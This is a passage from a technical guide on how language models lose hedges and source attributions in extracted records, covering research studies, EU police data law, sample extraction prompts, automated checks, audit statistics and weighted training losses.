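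Many later datasets label only the writer's view and omit those of other sources. Examples are ModaFact, a recent Italian collection, and the version of FactBank used in *Neural models of factuality* (2018). In such data, "Brandt took the money" is labeled "unknown". That is right for the writer, but a model trained only on these labels won't learn to record that Abel asserts it and Brandt denies it.

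Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on the original FactBank sentences, without summarizing or rewriting them. A small trained model first marked the events, and the language model then had to identify the sources and label each source's view of the events. An answer counted as correct only if the source, event and label all matched. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models.

| Model | Writer's view | Views of people and organisations in the text |
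|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.789 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.776 | 0.253 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.776 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4o | 0.732 | 0.229 |

The right-hand column understates how well the models label status. Murzaku and Rambow sorted 326 of DeepSeek R1's errors on these views. In 150, the model missed an event or marked something that FactBank doesn't count as one. Only 53 were wrong labels, such as treating the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as true or probable.

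The other 123 errors, the largest single group, were wrong sources. DeepSeek R1 often named the writer when the claim belonged to somebody in the text, so "Abel alleges" became the report's own assertion. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. Even so, a builder should score the source separately from the label, because a system can assign the label "true" correctly and still attach it to the wrong person.

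### News databases

Political scientists turn news reports into databases of who did what to whom. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, Murugesan (2026) studies language models that are given a report and two named parties and must label what one did to the other. The coding schemes have rules for distinguishing an action that occurred from one that someone promised, refused or halted. These rules separate a threat from an attack, but a coder still has to decide what to do when only one side says the attack happened.

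ACLED, a project that tracks political violence worldwide, describes its contents as "reported information". In an example from ACLED (2019), the Sudanese army claims to have killed between 41 and 100 rebel fighters and taken control of Angartu. The coders enter the event as the government regaining territory and record 41 deaths. Using the lowest figure is cautious, but both the victory and the death toll still rest on the army's word, and someone adding up deaths can't tell that from the number 41.

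Expert coders differ in how they handle such reports. In *Measurement issues in conflict event data*, Öberg and Yilmaz re-examined cases where ACLED and another database, UCDP, seemed to disagree. They trace most of the differences to coding rules, standards for judging sources, and errors in how an earlier article presented UCDP's data. An AI coder can therefore be right under one database's rules but wrong under another's, so its instructions need an explicit rule for claims that only one side makes.

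Some databases now have no human coder at this step. GDELT Cloud's *conflict data* service generates events automatically from groups of news articles, following ACLED's categories. The company labels the service a beta and says its accuracy will improve. Each event links to the articles, so a user can at least check who made the claim. An automated coder can also record the accusation itself as the event, because the report states as fact that Abel accused Brandt, whatever happened to the money.

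### Court documents

A court judgment mixes what each side claims with what the court decides, often in the same plain style. If Brandt's employer sued him, the judgment might have a section headed "The claimant's case" that reads: "Mr. Brandt stayed behind after closing. He opened the drawer and removed $400." Neither sentence contains "alleges", because the heading attributes the whole section to the employer. A system that processes only a few sentences at a time, like the fine-tuned Llama model that labelled hospital notes, would treat both as facts.

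American court opinions contain a harder version of this problem. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge generally has to assume that the complaint's allegations are true. The opinion may mention this once and then narrate the allegations for several pages as if they had happened. An extraction system that receives only a page from the middle cannot detect that the court has not found any of these allegations to be true.

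Court decisions also need careful labels. An acquittal means the prosecution didn't prove its case, so the record should say "acquitted", not "did not take the money". A civil court usually needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. If an appeal court overturns a finding, the record should keep the finding and mark it as overturned.

The system needs each statement's location in the document, its speaker, and the stage the case has reached. Evaluations should measure the share of allegations that the system records as findings, because an overall accuracy score would hide these errors.

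### Splitting text into single claims

Automated fact-checkers often split a text into short claims and check each one separately. Some extraction systems do the same before they assign labels. The splitter breaks up long sentences and replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense on its own. "According to Abel, Brandt took the money and left by the back door" becomes "Brandt took the money" and "Brandt left by the back door". The splitter has discarded "according to Abel" as if it were only an introduction, although it applied to both claims.

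The split also changes what the fact-checker has to verify. Anyone can confirm from the report that Abel made the accusation, but finding out whether Brandt took the money requires an investigation. If the claim keeps "according to Abel", a careless checker may mark it "true", and a careless reader may then conclude that Brandt took the money. The safest output puts the statement and its source in separate fields, each with its own verdict.

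*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent this loss by splitting sentences and then checking the result. Tran, Mai and Le prompt the model to keep the same reporting verb and never to rewrite reported intentions as events. They compare their prompt with the one from FActScore, an earlier method for splitting text into facts. In one example, FActScore's prompt turned "said they thought" into a plain statement of belief. In another, it weakened the attribution in a sentence that began "Facebook post says", while CREDENCE kept the attribution.

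The checks that decide whether CREDENCE accepts a split don't cover reporting verbs. They test whether each claim makes a single assertion, whether all the names, dates and amounts appear somewhere in the output, and whether any two claims are near-duplicates. For example, a model could split the invented sentence "Abel closed the shop and alleged that Brandt took $400" into "Abel closed the shop" and "Brandt took $400". This split passes because each claim makes one assertion, both names and the amount are kept, and the claims don't repeat each other, but it states Abel's allegation as fact.

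Tran and colleagues measure reporting verbs separately. They report coverage of 0.95 to 0.97 with a list of 27 verb forms and 0.98 to 0.99 with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper gives formulas for its main measures but not for this one. If sentences without a reporting verb count as covered, a high score could partly reflect how few sentences contain one. The list has "alleged", "denied" and "said" but not "alleges", "denies" or "says", so matching against it would find no reporting verb in the workplace report. Tran and colleagues leave the missing forms to future work.

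CREDENCE's splits led to more accurate fact-checking than FActScore's on all five datasets in the comparison, by 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points. CREDENCE's prompt also preserves names and numbers and splits less aggressively, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping the reporting verbs.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system. Before Claimify splits a sentence, a model checks whether it is clear who makes each claim. In "Sustainable manufacturing, as emphasized by John Smith and Jane Doe, is critical", Smith and Doe may have called sustainable manufacturing critical, or they may only have emphasised it while the writer added that judgment. If the surrounding text doesn't show which is true, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.

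For the remaining sentences, the prompt describes it as "critical" to preserve who said or did something. It also includes a warning against attributing too much to that person. If John praises Project Alpha, "which aims to double customer satisfaction", the statement about the aim probably comes from the writer and can stand as a separate claim.

A fact-checking system can reasonably drop unclear sentences, because each one it drops is only one less claim to check. In a complaints file, the same step could delete an accusation or, worse, the denial of it. Anyone who adapts this step for complaints should have a person review the unclear sentences instead.

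Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and found that 99.0% of its 12,406 claims followed from the source. Three other methods scored 89.1%, 96.6% and 99.2%. This test should catch lost attribution, since "Abel alleges that Brandt took the money" doesn't imply that Brandt took it. But they give no separate score for attributed claims. If 5% of the claims were attributed, the 1% of errors could in principle include a fifth of those attributed claims. The language model that judged the claims also disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80, so differences of a point or two mean little.

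### Beliefs that the model knows to be false

A model can also get an attributed statement wrong because it tries to judge whether the statement is true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built KaBLE, a test of whether models separate belief from fact. One task tells the model "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether X is true or false. When X was false, the 15 models in this first study were right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the false belief belonged to a third person, as in "Mary believes that X".

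The published study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The table shows how much worse models did on false beliefs than on true ones.

| Models | "I believe that..." | "Mary believes that..." |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

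The newer models had almost no trouble with the third person, which most police and workplace reports use, but they still had trouble with the first person, which is often used in complaint forms, witness statements and patients' messages. If a patient writes "I believe the vaccine gave me flu", a doctor may need to know about that belief even if it's wrong.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person task on 10 openly available models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, including "was told" and "read online". With "I believe", the models' average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements. A system that handles "believes" well may therefore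 fail on another verb.

The models' written reasoning suggests that many of the errors came from fact-checking, which nobody had asked for. In about 43% of sampled answers, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. Nguyen and Salim then changed the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they told the models not to fact-check and fell to 37.2% when they told them to.

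KaBLE is only an indirect guide to extraction. Its statements are clearly true or false, so a model can check them against what it learned in training, but it learned nothing there about Brandt and the $400. The correct answer to the belief question is always yes, so the task can't show whether a model attributes beliefs to people who don't hold them. Nguyen and Salim tested none of the leading closed models. Still, anyone extracting claims about medicine, history or public figures should test false statements separately, and should tell the model to record who claims what without judging the claim.

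Reporting verbs can also influence how readers judge a claim. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found, across 41 openly available models, that "John thinks" made models and people more likely to suppose John was mistaken. "Claims", "says" and "admits" probably also affect readers' judgments differently, so a record should keep the original verb rather than replace it with "states".

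### The duty in EU police law

European police forces have a legal reason to keep these distinctions. *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) requires EU member states to pass laws on how police, prosecutors and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data, including by automated means. It wouldn't cover the shop's own file on Brandt, but it would cover the data from the shop's report once the police entered them in their system.

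Article 6 requires a clear distinction, "where applicable and as far as possible", between different kinds of people. Its examples are people who there are serious grounds to believe have committed or are about to commit a crime, people convicted of one, victims and possible victims, and others such as witnesses and contacts. Abel's accusation alone may not amount to serious grounds against Brandt. A system that files every accused person as a suspect therefore makes a legal judgment that an officer should make. Since the list only gives examples, a police force could add a category for people who have been accused but not yet assessed by an officer.

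Under Article 7, authorities must distinguish data based on facts from data based on personal assessments, as far as possible. An officer's remark that Brandt "seemed evasive" is an assessment. Abel's accusation is harder to classify, because it is a fact that she made it, but it has not been established that he took the money. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a legal paper, describes the distinction between facts and opinions as one of the directive's unresolved conceptual problems.

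Under the directive's preamble, the accuracy requirement for statements in court proceedings covers only whether someone made a particular statement, not whether it is true. By that standard, "Abel alleges that Brandt took the money" is accurate if Abel did allege it, but "Theft, Brandt" is not an accurate record of what she said.

When one authority sends data to another, Article 7 also requires the sender to add, as far as possible, the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete and reliable the data are. For Brandt, that would include the name of his accuser, his denial and the absence of any finding. If the sender later discovers the data were wrong, it must notify the recipient without delay, so the system also has to log where it sent each record.

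## Prompts, checks and audits that catch lost hedges

Words like "possible" or "alleges" can disappear when a system reads a text, when it chooses a label, or when another model later shortens the record. The procedure below guards against all three losses. The evidence for it comes from separate studies of single steps, since nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

1. Extract from the original text, not from a summary.
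2. Ask for the quoted words before the label.
3. Make status a required field, with "possible" and "not documented" among its values.
4. Define each value with a borderline example.
5. Use an ordinary program to compare the hedges in the source with the recorded status.
6. Send mismatches to a person.

### The original text and exact quotations

Du and colleagues found that prompting a model to keep hedges when it summarises helps only partly, so the safest course is to skip the summary. Retrieving only the relevant passages may not be safe either. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* reports that this also cut the rate of conversational hedges. If a document is too long to process at once, a builder can split it into whole sections and keep the headings.

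If a model has to quote its evidence, a program can check the quotation. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, Andrew (2026) had a Mistral model state the order of two events in invented clinical notes and quote its evidence. A program rejected any quotation that did not appear in the note or was too short to mean much. When the model answered, its quotations covered 85% of the reference evidence, and 86% of the quoted text fell inside that evidence. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the same model had helped locate the reference passages.

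A genuine quotation can support a wrong label if it leaves out the hedge or the attribution, as "Mr. Brandt took the money" did, so the prompt should ask for the complete sentence and any heading or earlier sentence it depends on. It is not yet known whether quoting first reduces collapse. Murin tried such a prompt but had no human labels to score it against.

### Values that the model can use

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tests what models do when a form doesn't allow the honest answer. Thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to social media posts when they could see only the number of likes and replies, not the replies themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which the model invented a reaction.

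| Model | Free text | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku scored 0% on the last form because it refused to fill it in, and that refusal would have crashed most software. Usman also tested six models on that form with an instruction not to guess, which made no difference for four of them. In a second test, on support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation. The mood field had a fixed list of values, whereas the quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write that no quotation was available.

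Usman tested missing information rather than hedges, but a model that has to record "possible pneumonia" in a yes/no field is in much the same position. Results from the open models also show that a model won't necessarily use a value just because it is available. A builder should test "not documented" on notes that don't mention the condition. The Mistral model never answered when Andrew added a sentence saying that the evidence was missing, but it still answered for 28% of notes when the evidence was missing without such a sentence.

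Providers offer modes that force a model's output to fit a form. These work for short forms, but *ExtractBench* (2026) found that they could lower validity and accuracy on complicated ones. Models never produced valid output for a form with 369 fields. A short form for each statement is safer, and a separate program can check that the status field contains an allowed value.

Written definitions help different readers reach the same judgment. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models grade the severity of errors in clinical notes. Kappa was 0.18, barely above chance, without written guidance and 0.66 with definitions, examples and a rule for ties. The test with guidance used different models and more items, so the guidance may not explain the whole gain.

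Where a definition appears also matters. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested identical definitions in the prompt and in the descriptions of a form's fields. Some models made little use of the field descriptions, while in others the descriptions overrode the prompt. Using the same wording in both places avoids a conflict.

### A sample prompt

Suppose the 72-year-old woman returns to the clinic a week later, and the doctor writes this invented note:

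> Ankle swelling, likely due to a sprain. CT ruled out pulmonary embolism. Pneumonia cannot be excluded on today's X-ray. Daughter reports that she is confused at night. If the confusion continues, screen for dementia.

The prompt could read:

> For each condition in the list, find every sentence in the note that mentions it. Then fill in these fields in order. Record how the note presents the condition. Do not judge whether it is true, and do not use medical knowledge to make a doubtful statement definite.
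>
> 1. Words: Copy the full sentence exactly. Include any heading or earlier sentence it depends on. If no sentence mentions the condition, write "none".
> 2. Person: Name the person the condition concerns.
> 3. Whose claim: Write "clinician" unless the note attributes the statement to someone else.
> 4. Status: Choose one value.
>
> - Present: The statement asserts the condition. In "bruising, probably from a fracture", the bruising is Present because only its cause is in doubt.
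> - Possible: The statement leaves the condition open. In the same example, the fracture is Possible. "No fracture seen, but poor views" is also Possible.
> - To be checked: The note mentions the condition only as something to look for, as in "rule out fracture".
> - Absent: The statement excludes or denies the condition, as in "fracture ruled out".
> - Conditional: The condition matters only if something else happens. "If the pain returns, X-ray for fracture" is Conditional, not To be checked.
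> - Not documented: No sentence mentions the condition. A medicine list without insulin does not make diabetes Absent.
>
> If two people make different claims, give each claim its own row.
>
> Conditions: ankle swelling, sprain, pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, confusion, dementia, diabetes.

A correct output would be:

| Condition | Words | Person | Whose claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle swelling | "Ankle swelling, likely due to a sprain." | Patient | Clinician | Present |
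| Sprain | "Ankle swelling, likely due to a sprain." | Patient | Clinician | Possible |
| Pulmonary embolism | "CT ruled out pulmonary embolism." | Patient | Clinician | Absent |
| Pneumonia | "Pneumonia cannot be excluded on today's X-ray." | Patient | Clinician | Possible |
| Confusion | "Daughter reports that she is confused at night." | Patient | Daughter | Present |
| Dementia | "If the confusion continues, screen for dementia." | Patient | Clinician | Conditional |
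| Diabetes | None | – | – | Not documented |

"Present" in the confusion row means that the daughter asserts the confusion. Anyone who needs only the clinician's findings has to filter by claimant as well as status.

### Checking the record by program

Once a record has a field for a claim's status, a program can check that field against the source without using a model. Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* gives three rules for such checks. A record must not mark a claim as asserted if the source hedges it, leave the speaker field empty if the source names a speaker, or leave the date field empty if the source gives a date. A builder can add the reverse of the first rule, which flags a claim marked "Possible" when the source contains no hedge.

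The program should search the whole source sentence, since the model may have cut the hedge from its quotation. It also has to interpret the value in the status field, because a detector that looks only for listed hedging words will report a lost hedge when "cannot be excluded" is recorded as "Status: Possible" and "possible" isn't on its list.

The list of hedging words is the weak point. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) tested word lists on sentences annotated by other researchers, mostly from biomedical papers, encyclopedia articles and news.

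| What the list looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Conditions ("if") | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 |

English has few common ways to say "not", but people keep finding new ways to express doubt. When Kwon added forty terms to a keyword list to catch a set of unusual hedges and attributions, recall rose from 25% to 92% on that set but was 14% on a new set of similar phrases. Keyword lists can also misclassify ordinary speech. In an example from *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), a list classed a speaker's "I think for everyone" as emphatic because the list included "everyone" but not "I think".

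A small model can find some of the hedges that a list misses. Kwon showed Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether it contained a hedge and, if so, which words expressed it. A program discarded answers that cited words not in the sentence. Recall on hedges rose from 0.62 to 0.79 on the same test sentences, with almost no loss of precision. The model only detected hedges, and code still did the comparison with the record.

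A mismatch should lead to a review, not an automatic correction. In the sample output, the program would flag the ankle swelling because its sentence contains "likely", and a reviewer would see at once that the record is right. Kwon found that about one flag in four was a false alarm on stored notes from AI memory systems, compared with about two in three on notes extracted from business email. Lost hedges were rare in the email notes, and most bad notes contained claims that the model had invented or wrongly inferred.

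Suppose a hospital records 10,000 statements, 500 of them hedged, and the system collapses 75 of the hedged ones. If a word list catches two-thirds of these collapses, reviewers will find 50 among roughly 70 to 150 flags, depending on the false-alarm rate, which is a manageable load. Asking models to search for errors of every kind produces far more work. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three commercial AI scribes, and a verification panel upheld only 618 of 5,898 suspected errors. The word list would still miss the other 25 collapses in the hospital example, so the procedure also needs an audit.

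### Which forms of a hedge survive compression

A correct record can still lose its hedge if another model shortens it, as AI agents often do with their stored notes. *Explicit, Not Longer* (August 2026) tests whether the form of the hedge affects its survival. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects such as medicine, news and scheduling, and gave each a source and a degree of certainty. A Claude model received each claim among seven unrelated notes and had to fit all eight into 25 words or, in a stricter version, 12.

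The claim, the other notes and the instructions stayed the same, and only the form of the source and certainty changed. The model then read the shortened text, without seeing the original, and reported whether the claim appeared as a fact, with a qualification or not at all. Each form had 360 trials per model. The table shows how often the qualification remained, with "The patient is allergic to penicillin" as the example claim.

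| Form | What follows the claim | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | (per her son; unconfirmed) | 14% | 41% |
| Brackets and padding | (per her son; unconfirmed). Filed with the rest. | 15% | 31% |
| Separate lines | from her son / unconfirmed | 21% | 43% |
| No brackets | Per her son; unconfirmed. | 21% | 54% |
| Labelled lines | SOURCE: her son / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed | 30% | 56% |
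| Full sentences | This came from her son. It is unconfirmed. | 34% | 54% |

Kwon reports the rates for brackets and labelled lines, and the other four rates can be calculated from the published differences between forms. Labelled lines beat brackets by 15.8 percentage points on Haiku (95% interval 10.8 to 20.6) and 15.3 on Sonnet (8.9 to 21.9). On Haiku, labelled lines did better for 37 claims and worse for 2, so the advantage did not depend on a few claims. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and got a difference of 15.6 points.

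Adding labels to the same lines raised scores by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Full sentences did about as well as labels, though the study can't show that the two are equally good. Changing the short phrases into full sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet, so the best wording depends on the model. Extra length didn't help either model. Padding seemed to hurt on Sonnet, but the effect reversed when Kwon scored the results with a word-matching program.

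Labelled lines did worst when sources disagreed, for example when the sales team named one office and the account plan named another. A single SOURCE line forces both claims into one phrase. Giving each claimant a separate row, as with Ms. Abel's accusation and Mr. Brandt's denial, should avoid this, but Kwon did not test it.

A hedge restored to the text may be lost again. In a small pilot, a model restored missing qualifications in eight of ten notes. The next round of compression removed all four that the model had put in brackets, but only one of the four on labelled lines. The repairs did not change the final verdict on any note.

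The study covers only two Claude models under severe word limits, and the advantage was small when the models had more room. Kwon's own reading of 50 shortened notes agreed with the model's in 86% of cases, but nobody else checked them. Even labelled lines lost the qualification in 70% of Haiku's trials. A database should therefore keep status in a column that no model rewrites, and use labelled lines only where a model has to compress the text.

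### AI judges as checkers

Many developers ask a second model, called a judge, to compare an output with its source and report errors. Fox and colleagues, whose company sells evaluation tools, tested judges on notes of medical consultations. They copied correct notes and introduced one error into each copy, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

The eight basic judges scored the flawed copy below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In practice a judge has no correct copy for comparison. The best of the basic judges that gave a score out of ten flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

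*AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found that models struggle to identify removed text, even when they have the original beside the shortened version. Fox and colleagues suggest this is because an omission, unlike a false sentence, leaves nothing for a judge to point to.

A lost hedge resembles both kinds of error, because the word "possible" is missing and the record contains an altered claim, "pneumonia", that a judge could compare with the source. Fox and colleagues don't score this case separately. The closest evidence is in *FACTWASH*, where Kwon gave judges 44 stored notes. A person had marked 20 of them as misleading, though not always because of a lost hedge. Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20 and Sonnet 5 missed 10. Haiku's output often stated that the note preserved the "core fact". Haiku caught 92% of the bad notes in a set that Kwon had written with unusual hedges and attributions.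 Judges may therefore catch the loss of an unusual hedge, such as "rumour has it", more often than the loss of a common one, such as "possible".

Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the facts in the source and checking each one against the note than by asking a judge whether the note was accurate, which is a reason for builders not to rely on the second method. A system that did the listing and checking in separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt that told the model to do the same, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% of these groups, at about a tenth of the cost.

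One way to catch lost hedges is to list every hedged statement in the source and check how the record presents each one. If the record has a status field, a program can do this check by reading the field. If the output is prose, the judge needs a closed question, such as "Does this text describe pneumonia as present, possible or absent, or does it not mention it?"

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides six ready-made questions about certainty, including whether a summary omits hedging language or presents a speculative idea as established. But the questions cover the whole summary at once. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, a judge that scored whole notes on several separate criteria reached only 57% on omissions, so the questions will probably work better if the judge answers them for one statement at a time.

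Any judge also needs to be tested on local text. On real notes from commercial scribes, the false-alarm rates of the two better methods rose to 22% and 44%. The true rates could be lower, because many of those notes may have contained errors that earlier checks had missed, but reviewers would still have had far more flags to read.

### Drawing the audit sample

An audit measures how many hedges the system loses despite these checks. If 5% of statements are hedged, a plain random sample has to be large to include enough of them:

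200 hedged statements / 0.05 = 4,000 statements

Sampling hedged statements separately avoids labelling the other 3,800. Auditors have to find the hedged statements in the source texts, because a sample of records marked "Possible" will miss every hedged statement that the system marked "Present".

A word list can do the first search but will miss the less common hedges. Suppose it flags 400 of 10,000 statements. At the precision and recall that Kwon measured, 356 of these are really hedged, and another 183 hedged statements are among the 9,600 that the list did not flag. The auditors should therefore also sample the unflagged statements and weight the two results by size. If the system collapses 12% of the flagged hedges and 30% of the others, its overall collapse rate is

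(356 × 0.12 + 183 × 0.30) / 539 = 18%

An audit that used only the word list would have reported 12%.

Two people should independently label each statement using the source, without seeing the system's answer. A later note is a poor substitute for the source, even if a doctor wrote it. When Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts, it found 163 places where a note presented as certain something that was uncertain in the transcript.

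The report should give the two labellers' kappa and their disagreements as they stood before a third person settled them. Even one person can be inconsistent. When Kwon relabelled 40 stored notes, only 28 labels matched the first round. If the labellers disagree often, the auditors can calculate the collapse rate against each person's labels and publish both figures.

### Counting the errors

Collapse and over-hedging need separate samples because they have different denominators. An invented audit might produce these results:

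| Status in the source | Statements | Error | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 200 | Recorded as Present | 30 | 15% | 10.7–20.6% |
| Present | 200 | Recorded as Possible | 4 | 2% | 0.8–5.0% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula when a rate is close to zero. With rate p, sample size n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

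(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 collapses out of 200, this gives (0.1596 ± 0.0504) / 1.0192, or 10.7% to 20.6%.

The formula assumes that the statements are independent. Ten statements from one note share an author and a style, so the true interval would be wider. Auditors can take one statement from each document or, as Fox and colleagues did, calculate the interval by resampling whole consultations.

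The lower rate can still produce more errors. If 500 of 10,000 statements are hedged and the rest are definite, a 15% collapse rate produces 75 collapses, while a 2% over-hedging rate produces 190 false hedges.

If the builder changes the prompt in response to an audit, the next audit needs new statements. Fox and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to improve a checking prompt, and the new version included an instruction to preserve certainty. It scored 5.2 points higher at detecting omissions on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on held-out consultations.

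### Setting a tolerable rate

The tolerable collapse rate depends on what a collapse costs and what it costs to prevent one. If a person checks every hedged statement and catches every collapse, checking pays for itself when the collapse rate is above

cost of checking one statement / cost of one collapse

Suppose a check costs $4 and a collapse in a research database costs $120 to find and correct later. The tolerable rate is then 4/120, or 3.3%. The lower end of the interval for the invented system's rate is 10.7%, so a person should check all its hedged statements. If the same system fills a list of patients to call, where a collapse wastes only $10 of staff time, the tolerable rate is 40%, well above the system's rate.

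To be reasonably sure that a system meets a limit, the builder should compare the limit with the upper end of the interval. With a sample of 200 and a limit of 3.3%, the system passes only if the sample has at most one collapse. Two collapses are only 1% of the sample, but the upper end of the interval is then 3.6%.

The relative harm of the two errors also helps determine whether a more cautious prompt is worthwhile. Suppose a new prompt lowers the collapse rate from 15% to 10% but raises over-hedging from 2% to 3%. Among the same 10,000 statements, it prevents 25 collapses and adds 95 false hedges. The new prompt is better only if a collapse does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a false hedge.

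Average harm can hide rare but serious errors. Recording "possible HIV" as HIV could do far more harm than recording "possible sprain" as a sprain, so conditions like HIV need their own error limit and audit sample. If the limit is too low to confirm with a sample of practical size, a person should check every hedged statement about those conditions.

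## Training models to keep the status

Models often drop hedges that they can recognise when asked. Training changes the parameters, the numbers inside the model that produce this habit, whereas a prompt only adds an instruction to each request. Du and colleagues describe fine-tuning and rewards for preserving uncertainty as stronger remedies than prompting, but they tested neither.

Training can also teach a model conventions that are hard to write down, such as what one department means by "likely". Small models can improve a lot. *ChestPheNoT* starts from Qwen2.5 3B, an openly available model that fits on one graphics card. Given a prompt and one worked example, the original model had a macro-F1 of 52 out of 100 for the status of findings in X-ray reports, and training raised this to 90. Much of the gain carried over to reports from another institution, where the score rose from 38 to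 59, but the trained model was still far from reliable there.

### Building the examples

A training example for direct labelling consists of a text, a finding and the correct status. To build its examples, *ChestPheNoT* used an existing labelling program, CheXbert, to mark the findings in 22,000 reports as present, absent or uncertain. A larger Qwen model then proposed supporting quotations, and a filter dropped every finding without a quotation that appeared word for word in the report.

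The filter confirms that a quotation is real, but it doesn't check whether the status is right. If CheXbert mislabels a hedged statement, the new model learns the same error.

"Uncertain" made up 9.8% of the training records, and it was still the status the model handled worst. On the other institution's reports, the model found 81% of the present findings with the right status and acceptable evidence, but only 12.5% of the uncertain ones. About two-thirds of its evidence for "uncertain" was wording such as "stable" or "unchanged". Such wording counted as uncertain in the human labels, but the AI judge that assessed the evidence was instructed not to count it, so part of the low score comes from conflicting definitions.

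Some training sets give uncertain and positive findings the same label. *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification* (2026) uses 50,000 radiology reports, of which 16,501 belong to a single class called "positive or uncertain". The software that labelled the reports had detected uncertainty, but the researchers then merged the uncertain cases with the positive ones. This may suit a system that only raises alerts, but a model that learns these labels perfectly gives "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" the same value.

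A builder may not need to retrain the whole model. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, so it is practical to keep a separate version for each hospital. *Assertion Detection Large Language Model In-context Learning LoRA Fine-tuning* (2024) reports promising results in detecting status with little training data.

### Giving rare statuses more weight

During training, the model gives each example's correct status a probability p, and the loss measures how far p falls short of 1. The usual loss for one example is −ln p. A weighted loss multiplies this by a number that depends on the status:

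loss = (1/N) × sum of [weight of the correct status × (−ln p)]

weight of a status = N / (K × number of examples with that status)

N is the number of examples and K is the number of statuses. With these weights, every status has the same total influence, even if it is rare.

Suppose a training set has 950 "present" statements and 50 "possible" ones. The weights are 1,000/(2 × 950) = 0.526 and 1,000/(2 × 50) = 10. A model that ignores the text and gives every statement a 95% probability of "present" has an unweighted loss of 0.051 on each present statement and 2.996 on each possible one. The table compares it with a model that also ignores the text but gives each status a 50% probability.

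| Probability of "present" for every statement | Average loss, unweighted | Average loss, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.199 | 1.524 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A model that ignores every hedge already has a low unweighted loss, so learning to read hedges would reduce that loss only slightly. Adding weights makes the loss high for a model that ignores them.

Weighting rare statuses more heavily makes the model's probabilities for them too high, which also encourages over-hedging. In this example, only 5% of the statements are "possible", but a model that can't tell the statuses apart minimizes the weighted loss by giving "possible" a probability of 50%. A builder can correct the probabilities in this example by dividing the odds of "possible" by 19, the ratio of the two weights. This changes odds of 1 to 1 into 1 to 19, or 5%.

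Very rare statuses get extreme weights. *Assertion Detection in Multi-Label Clinical Text using Scope Localization* (2020) describes a model trained with weights of this kind on two sets of notes. One set had 3,711 "present" examples and 147 "hypothetical" ones, so each hypothetical example would count as much as 25 present ones. In the other set the ratio was 252 to 1, and at that weight a few wrong labels could seriously harm training. The model scored 0.74 on "conditional" in the smaller set, against 0.39 for a baseline. But it also had a new design that located the scope of each status, and the test had only 19 conditional examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of weighting.

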